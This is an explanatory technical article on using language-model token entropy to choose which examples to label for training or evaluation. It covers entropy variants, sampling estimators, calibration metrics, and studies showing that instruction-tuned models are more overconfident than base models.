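# Token-Level Entropy as a Guide to Which Examples to Label, and How Language Model Overconfidence Undermines It

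## Choosing which examples to label by a model's uncertainty

In machine learning, a label is the correct answer for an item of data, or a judge's verdict on it. Unlabelled data is often plentiful, but a label usually comes from a person whose time costs money. People who train and evaluate models have therefore long looked for ways to spend a small labelling budget where it helps most. The most common method is to have the model score every unlabelled item by how uncertain its answer is, then send the highest-scoring items to the labellers.

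Suppose a team has 10,000 questions, money for experts to label 100 of them, and a language model that can score all 10,000 cheaply. The team could label the 100 questions with the highest scores, or pick 100 at random. Random choice is a strong baseline. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, its accuracy on 100 random ones will typically differ from the true figure by about four percentage points. Scoring is worthwhile only if it leads to a smaller error with the same number of labels.

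Labelling data can be expensive. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the example of speech, where labelling the phonemes in one minute of audio can take nearly seven hours. In a survey of language-processing researchers, *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), respondents still expected annotation to matter despite the widespread use of language models. But uncertain cost savings remain one of the main obstacles to active learning, as they were in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier.

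### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, $x$, it computes a number $L(y;x)$, called a logit, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary $V$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp L(y;x)}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp L(z;x)}$$

Entropy condenses a whole distribution into one number for how spread out it is:

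$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model answering a four-option question gives A a probability of 0.7 and B, C and D 0.1 each, the term for A is 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, the other three are 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230 each, and the entropy is their sum, 0.94 nats. An even spread over the four options would give the maximum, ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With 0.97 on A and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats.

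Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. If the right option is C, the entropy of that last distribution is still 0.17 nats, and a rule that favours high entropy will skip the question. The calculation also covers only one token. A fifty-token answer has fifty such distributions, and there are several ways to combine them into a single score.

An acquisition function is a rule that gives each unlabelled item $x$ a score $a(x)$ for how useful its label is likely to be. The pool is the set of $N$ unlabelled items (here 10,000), and the budget is the number $M$ of labels the team can afford (here 100). Entropy is one possible score. Settles describes two similar ones: least confidence, which uses only the probability of the top answer, and margin, which uses the gap between the top two. When there are two possible answers, all three scores pick the same item. With more answers, they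 can pick different items, and the comparisons Settles reviewed had mixed results.

There are also two ways to act on the scores. The team can sort the pool and take the top 100. Or it can draw items at random with probability in proportion to the score,

$$q(i) = \frac{a(x_i)}{\sum_j a(x_j)},$$

so that a question with twice the entropy is twice as likely to come up. This looks like a detail, but a sorted list gives the other 9,900 questions no chance of selection at all, and for evaluation that turns out to be a serious problem.

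### Labels for training and labels for testing

In active learning, the labels are used to train a model. Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop in *From Selection to Generation*: train on the labels so far, score the pool, label the selected items, add them to the training set and repeat until the budget runs out. Settles gives an example in which a logistic regression classifier separated baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection of 2,000 Usenet messages. It reached 81% accuracy with 30 labels picked by uncertainty, compared with 73% with 30 picked at random.

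In active testing, the target model stays fixed, and the labels serve to estimate its error over the whole pool. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues introduced the framework in *Active Testing* (2021), where they complained that research on active learning had mostly ignored the cost of labelling test data.

Labelling only the highest-entropy examples can bias an estimate of the model's error rate. Suppose the target model gets 20% of the 10,000 questions wrong, but 50% of the 100 with the highest entropy. A team that labels those 100 and reports the plain average will put the error rate at 50%. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this bias with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). The team draws items at random with known probabilities and gives more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. The estimate is then right on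 average for any acquisition function, provided every item has some chance of selection.

The same bias is less of a concern in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that removing it helped linear regression, but that for neural networks with little data, removing it could have no effect or make results worse, since the bias can reduce overfitting.

Training and testing also call for different scores. For testing, the theory is fairly clean: the ideal is to sample each item in proportion to the target model's expected loss on it. Nobody knows that loss before labelling, so Kossen and colleagues let a surrogate model stand in for the truth. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the surrogate gives to answer $y$, and $p_f(y \mid x)$ for the target's. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the target gave to the correct answer, the estimated expected loss is

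$$a(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln p_f(y \mid x).$$

This is the cross-entropy between the two models, and it is large where they disagree or where the surrogate is itself uncertain. Running a big target model over the whole pool is expensive, however. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, therefore put the surrogate's probabilities in both places, which leaves

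$$\hat{a}(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \pi(y \mid x),$$

the surrogate's predictive entropy. So in active testing entropy is more than a rule of thumb. It is an estimate of the loss, on the assumption that the surrogate's probabilities are about right both for the true answers and for the target model. That is a lot to assume.

Expected loss is a poor guide to which examples to label for training. If a question is so ambiguous that experts split evenly on it, the expected loss stays high however much data the model sees, and the model learns very little from one more label on it. Popular active learning scores, such as mutual information, therefore try to count only the uncertainty that more data could remove. An evaluator still needs the ambiguous question, because it adds to the error being measured. When Kossen and colleagues chose test examples for a small Bayesian neural network that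 classified pictures of clothing, plain predictive entropy gave better estimates than mutual information. That result comes from one image model, but the explanation, that all uncertainty counts in testing, should carry over. A finding that entropy works or fails is hard to interpret without knowing whether the labels were for training or testing.

### Calibration and ranking

How far to trust a surrogate's probabilities depends a good deal on how its developer trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has had further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Chatbots are instruction-tuned, and so are most of the models a team would use to score 10,000 questions.

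A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies: of the answers it gives 70% probability, 70% are right. It is overconfident if its probabilities run higher than its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

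$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b) \right|$$

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, computed expected calibration error (ECE) for the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Average ECE was about 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the tuned models in their normal chat format, even though the tuned models answered more questions correctly.

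For selection, a score must put items in a useful order. The standard measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Ties count as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, which matters when many answers have the same score.

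Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's confidence to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. Suppose it gets 70% of its answers right. The answers at 0.9 are all correct, a gap of 0.1, and the answers at 0.8 are all wrong, a gap of 0.8, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. This is terrible calibration, but the AUROC is 100%, and selecting the answers at 0.8 would find every mistake. A model that reports 0.7 on everything and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 50%, so its scores are no help in choosing what to label.

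Real models show milder versions of both patterns. Most of the 14 chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested were overconfident, but among the ten most accurate, the probability of the chosen answer separated right from wrong better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. Conversely, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose ECEs were too close to tell apart, between 0.036 and 0.043, but whose resolution differed. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between low-confidence and high-confidence groups. One signal, a measure of consensus in the model's behaviour, had more than double the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is imperfect.

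AUROC also suits an entropy score better than ECE does. ECE treats the score as a probability of being correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that a token score need not be a probability of this kind, and entropy, measured in nats, is not one. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it can be computed from entropy with the sign reversed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

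Calibration affects selection when questions are sampled in proportion to their scores. It doesn't matter when the top 100 are taken from a sorted list, because any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the same 100 at the top. Entropies of 0.02 and 0.002 nats both mean "nearly certain", but under proportional sampling the question at 0.02 is ten times as likely to be chosen. Kossen and colleagues guarded against the most extreme effects by giving every item a minimum chance of selection.

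### The complaint about entropy, and three possible causes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize token-level entropy in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They argue that modern language models are so overconfident that their entropies collapse into "a narrow low-entropy band", which makes it hard to distinguish one item from another. They also argue that entropy rises when a model has several ways to phrase the same answer.

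Asked for Australia's capital, a model might be equally likely to begin with "Canberra", "The" or "It". The entropy of that first token is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, even if the answer is the same each time. A model that puts a probability of 0.99 on "Sydney" and 0.01 on "Canberra" has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, and is wrong. Overconfidence therefore moves hard questions down an entropy ranking, and variation in wording moves easy ones up. With both faults, the ranking could end up close to random, or worse.

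Neither criticism is enough to explain a failed experiment, though, because at least three different causes can produce the same result. Liu and colleagues found that token-averaged entropy with LURE did not beat random choice. But semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, also failed with LURE, and they eventually attributed the failures to the estimator.

An uncertainty score may be a poor guide to which examples to label. Kossen and colleagues give a fairly clear example, using an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures. When the classifier's own predictive entropy guided the choice of test items, the error estimates were worse than with random choice. When a surrogate model, a random forest, guided the choice instead, the estimates were better than with any other method tried, although the forest was about as accurate as the classifier. The estimator and the task were the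 same both times, so the poor estimates came from the classifier's entropy scores.

**A bad estimator.** A score can be informative overall and still distort the error estimate through the weights. Under LURE, with a pool of 10,000 and a budget of 100, an item drawn first at a tenth of the uniform rate gets a weight of about 9.9. If the target model got that item wrong, the item raises the estimated error rate by about ten percentage points, compared with one point under uniform sampling. The natural way to check whether the estimator is at fault is to keep the score and change the estimator.

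On some tasks, even excellent selection would barely beat random choice. Researchers can test for this by giving the selection rule information that nobody has in practice. Liu and colleagues did this on one benchmark, dividing the labels among groups of questions according to how much the target's errors actually varied within each group. The mean squared error fell by only about 17% on average, roughly the same reduction as using 120 random labels instead of 100. This is the upper limit for that particular grouping, and a better grouping might allow a larger reduction.

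In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues used entropy to choose prompts for preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. The gain over random choice was negligible. They argue that strong pretrained models leave selection little room to help. But they compared only one selection rule with random choice, and they could have got the same result if entropy was a bad signal.

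## Computing entropy from token probabilities

Researchers use the name "predictive entropy" for several calculations on a language model's output, which can rank the same questions differently. An invented example shows how the calculations differ. A team asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. The right answer is George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. For simplicity, each word is one token and the model can give only three answers. Its first token is "George" with probability 0.8 or "Mary" with probability 0.2. After "George" it continues with "Eliot" (0.9) or "Sand" (0.1), and after "Mary" it always continues with "Ann Evans".

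| Answer | Probability $p$ | $-\ln p$ | Tokens | $-\ln p$ per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | 0.72 | 0.329 | 2 | 0.164 |
| Mary Ann Evans | 0.20 | 1.609 | 3 | 0.536 |
| George Sand | 0.08 | 2.526 | 2 | 1.263 |

### Entropy along a single answer

First-token entropy uses only the distribution at the start of the answer. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50 nats. The team can compute it from one pass of the model, without generating an answer. It is the natural choice for multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, where the team can restrict the sum to the option letters and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. It suits free text less well. The first token in the example only determines which of two names the answer uses for the same woman, and the risk of a wrong answer comes entirely from the second token.

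Token-averaged entropy covers the whole answer. The model generates an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the team computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, and then it takes the mean:

$$\bar{H}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. For "George Eliot" the two entropies are 0.500 and 0.325, and the mean is 0.41 nats. If the model happens to produce "Mary Ann Evans" instead, the entropies are 0.500, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.17. So the score depends on which answer the model gave as well as on the question, and the team should generate answers to all 10,000 questions in the same way. Even the token that marks the end of the answer makes a difference. Counting it as a third position with zero entropy would lower the score for "George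 Eliot" from 0.41 to 0.28.

Padding has a larger effect. Suppose the model puts the name in a full sentence, which adds eight nearly certain tokens with an entropy of 0.02 nats each. The sum of the entropies rises slightly, from 0.83 to 0.99, but the mean falls from 0.41 to 0.10, although the model's uncertainty about the author has not changed.

One remedy is to average only over the tokens that matter. Shang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *HepUKE*, tried a similar approach with a model that writes programs for particle-physics analysis. They chose an example program to show the model according to how much it lowered the entropy of the model's output. When they weighted the entropy of the event-selection code, the part most specific to each task, the generated programs reached 65.0% of the best achievable score for physical accuracy, compared with 63.8% when they weighted the entropy of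 the whole program. That is a small gap on 200 test programs, and the method requires knowing in advance which part of the output matters.

### Entropy over whole answers

Sequence entropy treats each complete answer as one outcome:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x), \qquad \ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the example the three terms are 0.237, 0.322 and 0.202, which add up to 0.76 nats. A real model has far too many possible answers to list, so the team samples $S$ of them and averages:

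$$H(Y \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \ln p(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used this estimate to rank prompts for preference training.

The length-normalised form divides each sampled answer's $-\ln p$ by its number of tokens before averaging. Weighting the last column of the table by the answers' probabilities gives 0.33 nats. Although both measures are "per token", this one differs from token-averaged entropy because it uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, while token-averaged entropy uses the full distribution at every position.

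Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call the sum of the token entropies along a sampled answer its realised entropy, and note that its average over the model's answers exactly equals the sequence entropy. In the example, the sum is 0.825 for any answer that starts with "George" and 0.500 for "Mary Ann Evans". The average is 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.500, which is again 0.76.

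None of these scores accounts for meaning. They count "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" as different answers, whereas semantic entropy would count them as one.

### Whether to divide by length

Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so $-\ln p$ never decreases as the answer gets longer. A 200-token explanation with 0.05 nats of entropy per token totals about 10 nats, while a one-letter answer spread evenly over four options has 1.39 nats. Ranking a pool of questions with short and long answers by sequence entropy will therefore mostly select those with long answers, and sampling in proportion to sequence entropy will draw the explanation about seven times as often as the one-letter answer.

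Dividing by length removes this effect, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on the length of the answer. They think this is sometimes roughly true. It is doubtful for trivia questions whose correct answers are a word or two, because a model that gives a long answer may well be more uncertain, and dividing by length then discards useful information. They tested entropy with and without length normalisation on OPT, an early family of open base models, sampling ten answers per question. Normalising made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage whose correct answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, where nearly all correct answers are short.

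The strongest evidence against normalising comes from an older task. In sequence labelling, a model gives every word in a sentence a tag such as "organisation" or "location". Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, used the name "token entropy" for the entropy of the tag distribution averaged over the words of a sentence. They compared it with the unaveraged total and with the entropy over complete tag sequences. On each of eight datasets they selected up to 150 items for training and measured the area under the learning curve, with a maximum of 150:

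| Selection rule | Average area |
|---|---|
| Token entropy (averaged) | 78.0 |
| Random choice | 83.1 |
| Longest items first | 83.9 |
| Total token entropy | 90.7 |
| Sequence entropy | 91.4 |

On one set of news articles, averaged token entropy scored 38.9, about half the 78.8 for random selection. Settles and Craven found that averaging sometimes favoured short sentences with few or no names to tag. Picking the longest items did barely better than random, so a preference for long sentences doesn't fully explain the success of total token entropy.

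This result doesn't carry over directly to generated answers. A longer sentence contains more tags to learn from, and Settles and Craven measured labelling effort in sentences, not words or hours, whereas the length of a chatbot's answer is partly a matter of style. Their result is a good reason to compare the averaged score with random choice before relying on it for training, but it doesn't show that unnormalised sums would work better for language models.

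The choice of version made less difference in a recent comparison. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same fixed answers with all three whole-answer versions, using small Qwen models that could look up information before answering. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, the AUROCs were within two percentage points for both models tested. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, sequence entropy reached 69%, the length-normalised form 68% and token-averaged entropy 66%. With 1,024 questions in each test, gaps this small are weak evidence that one version is better. The choice might instead depend on computation, because the two sampled scores needed ten extra runs per question and token-averaged entropy needed none.

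### Errors from small samples

Unlikely answers have a disproportionate effect on entropy. "George Sand" has 8% of the probability in the example but contributes 0.20 of the 0.76 nats, more than a quarter. A sample of ten answers omits it 43% of the time, and the estimate then averages only 0.61 nats. Each time it does appear, it adds 0.25 nats to the estimate. Kuhn and colleagues note the same difficulty for sentences in general, where there are far more unlikely answers to miss.

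A team with access to the full distributions can reduce this noise by adding up the token entropies $H_t$ for each sampled answer, instead of the values of $-\ln P$ for the chosen tokens. "George Sand" then affects the score even if the model never produces it, because its probability is part of the distribution after "George". In the example, the standard deviation of a single sample falls from 0.73 nats to 0.13. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the same technique, known as Rao-Blackwellization, to a measure of how much two models differ. The technique usually makes entropy estimates less noisy, but not always. If all answers were equally likely, $-\ln p$ would be the same for each of them, and one sample would already give the exact entropy.

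For long outputs the difference between the two methods shrinks. Adding up full entropies means a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory when an answer has thousands of tokens. Yang and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that the cheaper quantity converges to the same value. For any $\epsilon > 0$, as the length of a sampled answer grows,

$$P\left( \left| -\frac{1}{|y|} \ln p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t H_t \right| < \epsilon \right) \to 1$$

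In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average negative log-likelihood tracked the average entropy more closely as answers got longer, and most of its spread disappeared within about the first ten tokens. This result was used to compute the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token.

The theorem applies to sampled answers. If the model always picks its most probable token, $-\ln P$ for that token cannot exceed the entropy at that position, so the average comes out too low. For "George Eliot" it is 0.16 nats per token, compared with a token-averaged entropy of 0.41. The theorem also doesn't help with a two-word answer, and it describes the entropy along one particular answer, which may differ from the average over all the answers the model could have given.

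If an interface returns only text, the team can sample several answers and compute the entropy of their frequencies. This estimate is too low on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the classical approximation for the shortfall as $(r-1)/2S$ nats, for $r$ possible answers and a large number of samples $S$. For the *Middlemarch* question, with three answers and ten samples, that is about 0.1 nats. The main cause is possible answers that never appear in the sample. In a simulation in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), 859 of 1,000 possible outcomes were missing from the sample, although together they had less than 5% of the probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that entropy computed from counts of meanings is also too low at practical sample sizes.

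A standard correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds $(D-1)/2S$, where $D$ is the number of different answers in the sample and $S$ is the sample size. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) considers it for samples of five, where it adds at most 0.4 nats. But if all five answers are different, the corrected score is 2.01 nats whether the model had six plausible answers or six hundred. The questions with the most possible answers, which a selection rule is meant to find, therefore tie for the highest score. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no estimator of entropy from discrete samples is unbiased in general, so no correction can fix this completely.

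Yang and colleagues warn against naive sampling even when token probabilities are available. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write out its reasoning on exam questions, estimated the entropy from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, and saw the estimate rise with each increase. They conclude that small samples systematically underestimate entropy because they miss the tail of the distribution. This is puzzling, because they describe the naive method as averaging $-\ln P$ over the sampled tokens. That average has the correct expected value at any sample size, provided the model samples from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. It is also the same arithmetic as the negative log-likelihood they recommend for long outputs. A small sample can easily give too low an estimate, as the *Middlemarch* example shows, but occasional large overestimates offset this on average. One would expect a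 steady rise if the entropy were estimated by counting answers. The practical advice is sound either way, and a team should increase the number of samples on a few dozen questions and check whether the scores, and especially their order, remain stable.

### Temperature, truncation and missing probabilities

Most software modifies the model's distribution before sampling from it. Temperature $\tau$ divides every logit before the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution. At $\tau = 0.5$, the first-token entropy in the example falls from 0.50 to 0.22 nats.

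Temperature can also change how items rank by entropy. Suppose that for one question the model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens, while for another it puts 0.8 on one token and 0.01 on each of twenty others. At $\tau = 1$ the entropies are 0.67 and 1.10 nats, so the second question ranks higher. At $\tau = 0.5$ they are 0.62 and 0.03, so the first question ranks far higher. Kuhn and colleagues found that on TriviaQA a temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC for both semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy. Higher temperatures made answers more varied but less accurate. They argue that earlier work, by using a temperature of 1.0, made plain entropy look weaker than it is.

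Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities. Yang and colleagues sampled with $p = 0.9$ and computed entropy on the truncated distribution. In the *Middlemarch* example, that setting would remove "Sand" after "George", which would eliminate the only wrong answer. The model's sequence entropy would fall from 0.76 to 0.50 nats, and the remaining entropy would come entirely from uncertainty about which of the author's two names to use.

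The team also needs to know whether the interface returns probabilities from before or after these adjustments. If the model samples at a low temperature but the interface returns the original probabilities, the average of $-\ln p$ over the sampled tokens estimates the cross-entropy between the sampling distribution and the original one, which is lower than the original model's entropy.

Many thousands of tokens have some probability at each position, but an interface may report only the top few. Shang and colleagues had the top 20 at each position from a DeepSeek model. They treated everything else as one extra outcome with the missing probability $m$:

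$$H_{\text{tail}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \ln p_i - m \ln m, \qquad m = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i$$

Merging outcomes cannot raise entropy, so $H_{\text{tail}}$ is a lower limit on the true entropy. The true entropy is highest when the missing probability $m$ is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which adds $m \ln(|V| - 20)$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2% of the probability missing, the true entropy could be up to 0.23 nats higher than $H_{\text{tail}}$. With 0.1% missing, the gap is at most 0.012 nats. The approximation is good when the model is confident and poor when it is very unsure, so $m$ is worth recording along with the score.

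Providers decide whether their commercial models return token probabilities, so a team should check the current documentation for the exact model before choosing a score. A team can avoid this problem by running a surrogate model with open weights, which lets it read the full distribution at every position.

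## Checking whether the model is overconfident, and why tuning makes it so

A team usually has to measure a model's calibration itself, because developers rarely publish it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds that none gives calibration results, although all nine list many other scores. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did show how post-training affected calibration.

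### Running the check

Overconfidence is easiest to check on multiple-choice questions. The team needs questions that resemble those in the pool and have known answers, and it should use the exact prompt it plans to use for scoring. For each question, the model's answer is the option letter with the highest rescaled probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Here are invented results for 1,000 four-option questions, sorted into five equal-width bins. The lowest bin is empty because the top option of four always has a probability of at least 0.25.

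| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 800 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.13 = 0.128.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. In this example all four points lie below it, so the model is overconfident. Points above it would mean underconfidence. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it can't show which of the two a model has, and the team should look at the diagram as well. The team should also note how many answers each point represents. Here 80% of them are in one bin, and a single average for that bin could hide much of the variation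 within it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) therefore also reports a version of ECE whose bins each hold about the same number of answers.

The check needs more labels than one might expect. In a bin of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 70%, the observed accuracy is off by about eight percentage points on average. ECE averages the absolute errors across bins, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. With 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.07.

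A team with only 100 labels can start with a cruder test, the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. ECE is never smaller than the size of this difference. At 80% accuracy the standard error is about four points, so a gap of 15 points would be obvious. The 100 questions should be a random sample. If the team picks questions for their high entropy, it will learn about calibration only where the model is least confident, but the damaging errors are the ones the model makes with high confidence.

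### Base and tuned models compared

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the six models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. For each model, they tested the base version with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned version with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned version with its chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's replies. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

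| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
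| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 68.1% | 72.9% |

Calibration got worse in all six models. On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat template added another 0.027, but the split varied by model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two contributions were almost equal, at about 0.05 each, while for Qwen3 4B the template made practically no difference.

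The larger model in each family has the lower ECE after tuning, partly because it makes fewer mistakes. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma 3 4B gets 41.9% of the questions wrong in its chat format, so its ECE of 0.42 is about what constant certainty would produce. The same is true of Gemma 3 27B, which gets 25.5% wrong and has an ECE of 0.25. Llama 3.1 70B gets 20.7% wrong and has an ECE of 0.11, about half what constant certainty would produce. Entropy will therefore vary very little between questions for the two Gemma models, and considerably more for the Llama model.

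Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE that uses the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. By that definition, a model that is always certain would have an ECE of only half its error rate, because it would also get credit for the wrong options it correctly rules out. For Gemma 3 4B, that would be 0.21. The published figures therefore look like ECEs for the chosen answer alone, and a team would need to do the same calculation to compare its own model with them.

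Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found the same pattern on a harder task, classifying sentences from medical abstracts by the kind of causal claim each makes. Pythia 7B, a base model, had an ECE of 0.13. Dolly 7B, which is Pythia after further training on instruction-following data, had an ECE of 0.36. For the 12B versions, the figures were 0.15 and 0.56. All four models did about as well as random guessing, but the base models' confidence was mostly between 30% and 35%, close to their accuracy of about 25%.

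Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe one model in that study as instruction-tuned, although it is labelled "qwen-7b-base". It gave most of its answers more than 95% confidence, got 32.8% of them right and had an ECE of 0.49. Because of the tuning, this result is poor evidence that base models can be badly overconfident. It is also a good reason to look up how the developer trained a model before trusting its label.

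The chat template may matter more when models answer in free text. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked 22,267 trivia questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The base version of Llama 3 8B made 18, while the tuned version made 637 with the chat template and 108 with the plain prompt. In the same order, the counts were 92, 924 and 378 for Qwen3 8B, and 63, 1,630 and 864 for Mistral 7B.

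Removing the template eliminated 85% of the extra errors for Llama, 66% for Qwen and 49% for Mistral, which doesn't support very well Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. Their tables are also inconsistent about some totals, and even about whether tuning made the models more accurate, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Either way, a team that checks a model with a plain prompt but uses it in chat format could get far too favourable a picture of it.

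### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether asking the models for their confidence would help. They used three measures: the probability a model gave to the word "true" when asked whether an answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and a phrase it chose from a seven-step scale running from "very low" to "very high". In chat format, every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base version on all three. The average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for the probability of "true", and from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages.

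They then compared the model's confidence in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's reply, as if the model had given it, and when the user supplied it. They tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers were wrong. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Average ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

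Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. The effect also appeared on mathematical word problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers presented as its own.

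Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would predict the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because the wording changed from "your answer" to "the answer" in at least one of the methods. Still, the effect is large and occurred with all three methods.

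The ownership bias affects a team that replaces entropy with a follow-up question about how sure the model is. It doesn't directly affect first-token entropy, because the team reads those probabilities before the model has given an answer.

### Why base models are calibrated

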